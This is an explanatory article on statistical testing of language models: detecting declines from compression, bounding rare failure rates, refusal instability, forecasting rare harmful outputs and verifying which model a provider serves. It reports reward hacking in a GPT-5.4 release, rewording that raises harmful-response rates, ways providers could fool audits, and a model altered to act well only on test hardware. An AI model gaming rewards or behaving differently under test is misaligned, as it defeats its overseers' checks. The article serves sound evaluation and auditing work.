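Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) recommends checking for a decline by giving both versions the same questions and comparing their results question by question, using a one-sided form of McNemar's test (1947).

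Suppose a test has 200 questions. The old version gets 160 right and the new version gets 152.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 151 | 9 |
| Old version wrong | 1 | 39 |

The 190 questions on which the versions agree provide no evidence about which is better. The other ten consist of nine losses and one gain. If the new version were just as good as the old one, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the chance of at least *b* losses is

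$$p = \sum_{j=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{j} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

For nine losses and one gain, *p* is 11/1,024, or 1.1 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But 14 losses and six gains would produce the same fall from 160 to 152, with *p* at 5.8 per cent. The two scores alone therefore aren't enough to judge whether the decline is real.

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and several altered versions, using 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

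| Change | Losses | Gains | Accuracy (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same model run again) | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Different type of GPU | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights and calculations | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and stored results | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

Running the same model again changed 331 results, nearly all on competition mathematics. The two 8-bit versions each changed more than 2,000 results, but only one was less accurate. A large number of changed results therefore indicates a decline only if clearly more results got worse than improved.

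Comparing the scores question by question made the test much more sensitive. The 0.79-point drop is 4.2 times its standard error in the paired comparison, but would be only 1.8 times its standard error if the tester treated the two scores as independent. Kübler and colleagues also detected a drop of 0.29 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, with a *p* of 0.025. A decline that small may not matter to users, who might prefer the cheaper model.

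The method can also expose software faults. A 4-bit version of the larger model scored 17.7 per cent in vLLM, compared with 57.2 per cent for the original. The drop was much smaller when the researchers ran the same 4-bit model in a different program, so they suspect a bug in vLLM.

Testing many versions makes false alarms more likely. Kübler and colleagues combine the six benchmarks in three ways and flag a model if any of the three *p*-values is below 5 per cent. In theory this allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15 per cent, although the actual rate should be lower. Their rule flagged one version of the 8-billion-parameter model, mainly because of 17 losses and four gains on GPQA, even though its overall accuracy had hardly changed. This version may really be worse at science questions, but a false alarm would be unsurprising among the 13 compressed versions they tested.

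A tester can drop many of the questions whose results don't change, because they lengthen the test without adding evidence. In one study, researchers ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro at temperature 0.3 and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the test almost in half but kept 86 to 89 per cent of the questions whose results changed in two compressed versions of the model. The shortened test is useful only for comparisons, because its average score does not measure performance on the full benchmark.

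Reasoning models usually run with sampling, so testers often ask each question several times. Counting the repeats as separate questions would make *p* far too small. Kübler and colleagues average the repeats for each question, then compare two models with a permutation test. The test randomly swaps the models' averages on some of the questions and recalculates the overall difference, 100,000 times. If the models are equally good, the real difference should look like a typical difference from these swaps.

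They tried this on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight OpenAI model, with 24 runs per question. When they repeated the whole test, the model scored 0.5 points higher, a difference well within chance variation. Limiting the model to 32,000 tokens of context lowered its score by 7 points, and none of the 100,000 random swaps produced a drop that large.

### What a test without failures proves

Comparing versions works when failures are common enough to count. A tester looking for rare failures may run a model 1,000 times and see none, which doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

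$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible rate (%) | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 | 139,000 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 300 |

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on a model's failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. A model with that failure rate would pass such a test about one time in 20, but the true rate could be far lower. Reducing the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests 10 to 20 runs for checking safety constraints, which is far too few if breaking the constraint would do serious harm.

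The formula also requires independent runs. Suppose an agent always fails on one prompt in 100 and never fails on the others. Running 1,000 different prompts once each would almost certainly reveal the problem, but running 100 prompts ten times each would miss it 37 per cent of the time, although both tests have 1,000 runs. If all 1,000 runs use the same prompt with greedy decoding on a deterministic server, the outputs are identical and count as a single observation.

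The limit applies only to the prompts and settings tested. A test at temperature zero, for example, would never reveal the refund agent's occasional denials. Marcuzzi and colleagues' tests of social bias showed that results obtained without reasoning may not apply with reasoning. The limit is also higher if the oracle misses failures. If it misses half of them, the highest plausible failure rate after 1,000 runs is 0.6 per cent.

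### Requests refused on one run and answered on another

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but many safety tests try each request only once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how consistently models refuse. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The table shows the percentage of requests whose five responses at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

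| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Many of the changes were between refusals and partial answers. Across all four temperatures, an average of 24.9 per cent of requests received more than one label. This fell to 11.4 per cent when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8 per cent when counting them as full answers. Inconsistency was most common where it is unclear what counts as harmful. In a separate analysis of Llama, 89 per cent of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were.

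Some of the inconsistency came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5 gave the same text all five times for 154 requests, but the judge labeled the identical texts differently for nine of those requests. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 51 of Qwen2.5's 81 label changes at that temperature. For Llama, the judge changed its label on only one of 643 such requests, so judge errors explain much less of Llama's inconsistency.

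Larsen also found that one run of Llama gives the same label as the majority of five 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature zero and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommended a single run for greedy decoding and more for higher temperatures. This advice is reasonable for finding the typical response, but not for finding rare failures. Under a majority vote, a request that the model refuses four times out of five counts as refused, even though one user in five would get an answer. Five runs would also usually miss rarer failures, since a model that answers a request 1 per cent of the time would refuse it all five times in 95 per cent of tests.

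Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used far more runs in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put each of 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy run (%) | 10,000 sampled runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
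| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The second column counts a request even if only one response in 10,000 was harmful, so it does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually gives harmful answers. Still, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B got the same score in the single greedy run, which did not show the difference between them.

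With so many responses, even a very accurate judge could produce misleading totals. If it wrongly labelled one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to have at least one harmful response when none did. The judge labelled only about one in 50,000 of Olmo-3-7B's responses as harmful, so it must have made this mistake less often on that model. Its error rate could have been higher on other models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes.

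They also had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, and found that rewording could change the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate was about 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 0.15 per cent for the most harmful rewording. The first figure is too low to confirm by direct sampling, and picking the worst of 25 rewordings naturally gives a high rate. But even a much smaller effect would make it unsafe to apply the limit from one wording to another.

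The study covered small, non-reasoning models in single-request conversations, so its rates may not apply to current reasoning models or to agents.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

If a model will answer a billion requests, its developer cannot run that many tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed extrapolating from a smaller test. They estimate the probability that each request leads to a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. Some requests will be more likely to cause a failure than others, even if no failure appears in the test.

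The method uses the highest of these probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large *n*, it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\, n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose that the riskiest request in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, as the number of requests rose tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest request in 100,000 would then have a failure probability of about 1.7 per cent, although none in the original test came close to that.

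Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The method underestimated the probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

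Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate from token probabilities but misses responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete responses and checked them for key terms, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Angell and colleagues later found a way to estimate the chance of any harmful response with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as direct testing. They sampled from a modified copy of the model in which harmful responses were more common, then corrected for the difference. For example, a response that was 100 times as likely in the copy counted as one hundredth of a response. This method requires access to the model's weights.

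The main assumption behind the forecasts is that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in actual use. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour, as people trying to misuse a model probably would. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten requests happen to be the riskiest. The largest extrapolation they checked was a factor of 1,000. They believe the method would work at larger scales, but they didn't test this.

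OpenAI researchers have tried to solve the problem of unrepresentative prompts by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used the share of new replies that contained a given kind of misbehaviour to forecast how common it would be after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

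Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate OpenAI later measured. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction 84 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous release, which works well when little changes. The simulation was more useful for behaviours that did change.

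The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Testers who build their own simulation should therefore check the tools as carefully as the prompts.

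Sample size still limits tests that use real conversations. Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003 per cent for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour, which is roughly what the formula gives for 100,000 replies without a failure. A behaviour just below that threshold would still appear almost 30,000 times in a billion replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes a method for estimating the probability of rarer events. When applied to cases in which models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, the method gave estimates that varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts.

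### What official guidance and developers ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a voluntary guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2. NIST took comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A separate NIST report on the statistics of benchmark testing, AI 800-3, used results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks to show that a more detailed statistical model often measures the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods.

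In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the US, the UK and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the NIST draft. It advises outside testers to choose enough questions and repeated trials to detect the differences they care about, within their budget, but doesn't set a minimum number. It also advises them to score every model in the same way and check automatic judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

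The advice on settings depends on the purpose of the test. To measure how well a prompt works, a tester should keep the prompt and settings constant. To find out what a model can do at its best, a tester may need to adjust them for each model, and should record every change and its effect. To predict performance in a product, a tester should use conditions that resemble actual use.

The network's guide focuses on tests of capability. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how often a model misbehaves, and tests of agents, although it says that much of its advice also applies to agents. It is therefore less useful for estimating rare failures.

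The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers safety more directly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and treats testing as continuing throughout a model's life. According to the international network's guide, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires tests to be reproducible and to give results that hold outside the test.

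The same appendix requires developers to use methods that bring out a model's full abilities, matched to what a person misusing it could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what developers report, and one of its examples is a pass@5 score. This score is a better measure than a single attempt when a user can try again. But if all five attempts fail on one task, the chance of success on a single attempt could still be as high as 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

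OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, include tests built from real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues found that these tests correctly predicted the direction of large changes only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the simulated conversations in the same categories. Difficult prompts are still useful for showing how a model behaves under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail. Williams and colleagues suggest that system cards should also include forecasts of failure rates and the rates developers measure after release.

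## Checking an output by running the model again

After an AI agent deletes a customer's records, its operator may run the model again on the logged input to check whether the model produced the delete command. A customer may want to check that a provider serves the model it sells. Someone who buys computation from strangers may want to repeat part of it before paying. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes this kind of check in the training of a reasoning model on answers generated by computers its developers didn't control.

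Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe two cases in *DiFR*. Moonshot AI found that when some companies offered its Kimi K2 model, the model's tool calls were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to those of a reference version. Anthropic disclosed that a fault in its own servers had prevented its model from picking the most probable tokens. The fault went unnoticed for weeks, even though some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

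### Why a mismatch proves little

The simplest check is to run the model again and compare the texts, but random sampling and rounding can each make the texts differ even when the model and prompt are the same. Even with greedy decoding, the most common text in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment with the Feynman prompt appeared only 78 times in 1,000 requests, so two such runs would match less than 8 per cent of the time.

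Suppose a checker thinks a provider is equally likely to be honest or to have substituted another model. On that prompt, an honest provider's answer would differ from the checker's at least 92 per cent of the time, and a substitute's answer would almost always differ. A mismatch therefore raises the probability of substitution from 50 per cent to at most 52 per cent.

Failing to reproduce an incident is similarly weak evidence. If a model issues a destructive command once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 new runs would miss it 90 per cent of the time.

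### Exact replay

Exact comparison works if the checker can recreate everything that affects the text. Qin and colleagues define the property this requires: when the model and deployment configuration are fixed, requests with the same prompt and the same initial random number generator state must produce logits that match to the last bit.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a full procedure for a commercial service the team is developing. The customer's request specifies the model, the software container, the type of GPU, the driver version, the decoding settings and the seed. The request can also include a code that ties it to any documents or tool results the prompt refers to. The operator runs the model and signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the output. (A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the data changes.) To check the result, someone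 else loads the same container on the same type of GPU, runs the request with the same seed and compares the hashes.

In the developers' tests, two servers with H100 GPUs ran a set of 1,000 prompts, and every hash matched across 10,000 runs. Runs on an A100 never matched runs on an H100. Many of the texts may still have been identical, because the hashes also covered the logits, and a difference in their last digits was enough to cause a mismatch. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the developers required error-correcting memory.

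*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies replay to fine-tuning that a customer pays a provider to do. An auditor repeats selected training steps from sealed records. In the main test, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 steps matched exactly, and the audit raised no false alarms on 15,000 honest records. However, if the sealed record lacked one identifier, a provider could swap the base model undetected.

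A match shows that the recorded configuration produces the recorded text. A provider that chooses its own seeds could still cheat by trying many of them and reporting the answer it likes best, so the customer should choose the seed, as in EigenAI. A mismatch is more informative here than in an ordinary re-run, but an incomplete record or a hardware fault could also cause one.

### Checking each token

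A checker with different hardware can test whether each token is plausible instead of requiring an exact match. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the token probabilities at every position. The model computes each probability from the provider's own earlier tokens, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

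Suppose a provider says it used greedy decoding. At one position, the token it returned has a recomputed probability of 0.466, and another token has 0.467. The gap between their logits is ln(0.467/0.466), or about 0.002. Cooper and colleagues found that changing the type of GPU typically shifts such gaps by about 0.06 in BF16, so rounding could easily have reversed the order. At a second position, the returned token has a probability of 0.001 and another token has 0.467. That gap is 6.1, about 100 times the typical shift, so rounding is not a plausible explanation for the provider's token.

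With sampling at temperature 1, the second token would be unremarkable, because a token with a probability of 0.001 should come up once in 1,000 such draws. To judge it, the checker needs the seed. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, uses the way vLLM and most other modern serving programs draw tokens. The program adds a random number *g_v*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, to each logit *z_v* and picks the token with the highest sum. The random numbers follow a distribution (the Gumbel distribution) that gives every token exactly its softmax probability of winning. A checker with the same seed can recreate these numbers and calculate how far the provider's token *t* fell short of the winner:

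$$\delta = \max_v (z_v + T g_v) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

For example, suppose tokens A, B and C have logits 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.3, 1.4 and −0.5. Adding each random number to its logit gives 2.3, 2.4 and −0.5, so the program should pick B. If the provider wrote B, the score is 0. If it wrote A, the score is 2.4 − 2.3 = 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it wrote C, the score is 2.4 − (−0.5) = 2.9, which is very hard to explain by rounding.

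One token is rarely enough to distinguish an honest run from an altered model. Over 98 per cent of tokens usually match exactly between honest runs, and a slightly altered model often matches on more than 95 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap extreme scores, average over many tokens and compare the result with averages from honest runs. The table shows how well this worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models to check, when the honest runs came from two types of GPU. The figures are a form of AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent.

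| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit stored results | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline claim is that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999. That figure includes thresholds with many false alarms, and the score is 0.98 under the 1 per cent limit on false alarms. The small temperature change was undetectable in this setup, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the checker used the same GPU type and software as the provider.

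The results depend heavily on which runs are counted as honest. When the researchers ran the unaltered Qwen model in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, its average score was 0.06, slightly higher than the 0.05 for the 4-bit model in vLLM. (These averages leave out tokens that the cutoff rules would have excluded.) They left the Hugging Face runs out of the main comparison because the differences seemed too large to accept as noise. That is defensible, but a provider using that software could fail the test without having changed the model.

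If the seed is unavailable, a checker can measure how improbable the provider's tokens are on average. This test needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some changes, such as compression, and it is easy to cheat. A 4-bit model tends to produce less probable text, but a provider can hide this by lowering the temperature slightly. In the experiments, the test then performed near chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

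Checking an output generated at temperature zero doesn't require a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B and checked about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's divergence score was close to that of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high score therefore shows that something differs from the checker's setup, but identifying the difference takes further work. A dishonest provider could also pass the check by serving the real model only when a customer requests temperature zero.

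### Fingerprints from inside the model

A provider can also send the checker numbers from inside the network. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte code. A 2,000-token answer would need about 16 kilobytes. The method uses large values because rounding affects them less than small ones. The checker runs the answer through the model again, recomputes the values and rejects the code if too many of them differ or if the typical difference is too large.

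Ong and colleagues reported that TOPLOC produced no false positives or false negatives when they changed the model, prompt or numerical precision. Their main tests used three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues later found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold missed smaller changes such as compression. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected a 4-bit Qwen model from two tokens, with an AUROC of 0.985 under the 1 per cent limit.

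These fingerprints show that the provider ran the stated model over the text, but not that the model chose the words. A provider could write any text, pass it through the real model and send a perfect fingerprint. Doing so would save little computation, so the method works well for detecting substitutes that need less computation, but poorly against someone who wants to alter an answer. Token-DiFR addresses this weakness by checking the choice of tokens, and the two methods can run together.

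### Comparing many outputs from two services

A customer who has neither the weights nor the seeds can still compare many answers from the suspect service with many from a trusted one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how often two answers to the same prompt have the same character in the same position. They then combine the average similarity within each group of answers, *s*(*P*, *P*) and *s*(*Q*, *Q*), with the average between groups:

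$$D = s(P,P) + s(Q,Q) - 2\,s(P,Q)$$

Suppose the trusted answers match each other in 20 per cent of positions, the suspect answers match each other in 24 per cent, and answers from different groups match in 18 per cent. Then *D* is 0.20 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.08. *D* should be close to zero if the two distributions are identical. The checker uses a permutation test, which shuffles the answers between the groups, to see whether 0.08 could be due to chance.

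In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical compressed or watermarked model 77.4 per cent of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial versions of Llama models in summer 2024, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and flagged 11. Only about 0.3 would be expected by chance, so most of the differences must have been real, though their cause was less clear. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were less varied, so a different decoding setting could be responsible.

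*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a more sensitive test that compares each answer with many answers from a local copy of the model. The test works only for open models, and the researchers haven't tried it against a provider that knows the method.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect service with a trusted one using only the text they return. Each service is asked to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option when asked to choose "at random". Suppose the number 7 makes up 600 of 1,000 answers from the trusted service and 15 of 50 from the suspect one. The difference is more than four standard errors, with a *p*-value below 0.0001. The method uses five such questions and combines the results so that one strong difference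 counts heavily. For example, *p*-values of 0.0001 on one question and 0.5 on the other four combine to about 0.0005.

The test was tried on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. With 50 answers per question, it was correct over 99.5 per cent of the time for each of the four models examined most closely, and each check cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. But that accuracy is an average over 15 substitute models and only one service running the model it claimed to run. If all the errors fell on that service, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 8 per cent.

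The test rejected honest services much more often when they used different settings. Adding instructions about the style or format of the answer made it reject the real DeepSeek Flash at least 99 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, but even minor changes led to rejection in up to 31 per cent of checks. Miao and colleagues state that the test alone can't distinguish a substitute model from a hidden prompt, an added search tool or another change on the server. *CertClaim* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier tests that compare a service with only one reference configuration. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which of several equivalent tools a model picks, since a different system prompt should affect this choice less than it affects the wording of an answer.

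A service can also cheat and still pass. It might recognise the test questions or send only some requests to a cheaper model. Miao and colleagues' method can estimate the share of substituted requests, with a typical error of about 6 percentage points when the true share is half, but only if the service substitutes at the same rate during the test as at other times. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass doesn't certify faithful service because it covers only the sampled outputs. Checking many services is also likely to produce false alarms. *KBF* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test at a 5 per cent level, at which about five of every 100 honest services would fail.

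### A verified output can come from a bad model

These methods only check where an output came from, so a model that gives dangerous advice can pass them all. They also don't show how the model would respond to a different prompt.

Even a proof that a provider ran the right weights may not guarantee that the model behaves as it did in testing. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for proving that a provider ran a model correctly, cites evidence that an attacker can alter a model so that harmless rounding differences between servers lead to different outputs. Such a model could behave well on the machine used for testing but badly on the one that customers use. The proof would verify the computation on the customers' machine without revealing the attack.

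### What providers would have to record

To replay an output exactly, a provider would have to keep the complete input, including the system prompt, the template, any inserted date and every tool result. It would also need the same weights, numerical format, software, GPU type, decoding settings and seed, and would have to run the model with deterministic kernels, which are usually slower.

Token checks require less control over the hardware, but the checker needs the weights and must know how the provider uses the seed to pick each token. Two programs with the same seed can pick different tokens if one adds random numbers to the logits and the other draws a point on a line. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers adopt the same sampling procedure and let customers set the seed for each request. They haven't tested their method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which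 a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. A provider that uses speculative decoding might also have to record which tokens came from the draft.

Statistical comparison requires the least cooperation because the checker mainly needs a trusted service to compare with, such as the vendor's own. Providers could prevent many false alarms by disclosing changes that would affect the output distribution, but when Gao and colleagues wrote their paper, only two of the nine companies they tested had disclosed any.

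Running the model over an existing answer is faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put checking at three to five times as many tokens per second as generation, and *INTELLECT-2* reports checks up to 100 times as fast as generation. Checking only a random sample of answers reduces the computation further. If an operator gains *G* from undetected cheating and loses *S* when caught, cheating loses money on average once the chance of a check exceeds *G*/(*G* + *S*). With a gain of $1 and a penalty of $99, the threshold is one answer in 100. This assumes that a check always detects cheating, which is reasonable for exact replay. Token checks may need thousands of tokens to detect a subtle change, so they are better at finding a lasting change to a service than at judging one short answer from an incident.

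Replaying a request raises a privacy problem because whoever does it has to process the customer's prompt, which may contain medical or business information. Alves and colleagues encrypt the logs and split the key among several parties, who release their shares only to a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that can prove which software it is running. Customers then have to trust the enclave and the parties who hold the key. Alves and colleagues also list the operator as unable to read the prompts, but in their protocol the operator runs the model and encrypts the request and output afterwards, so it presumably can read them unless it also uses an enclave.

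Vendors of closed models keep the weights secret, so outsiders can't use the token checks on Claude or GPT-6. The vendors can use the checks internally, which might have exposed Anthropic's fault sooner. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to involve outsiders without revealing the weights. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the weights, and later proves that its computation stayed within a set tolerance of that model.

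Such proofs used to be too slow for practical use. Karvonen and colleagues report that one 2024 system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving 2,000 tokens would take almost 19 days. Newer designs are intended for practical use. In *Sable* (2026), the verifier recomputes the random numbers used for sampling and checks the tokens, the decoding rule and the commitment to the weights. But this last check shows only that the provider used the weights it had committed to. Someone the customer trusts still has to confirm that those weights belong to the advertised model.
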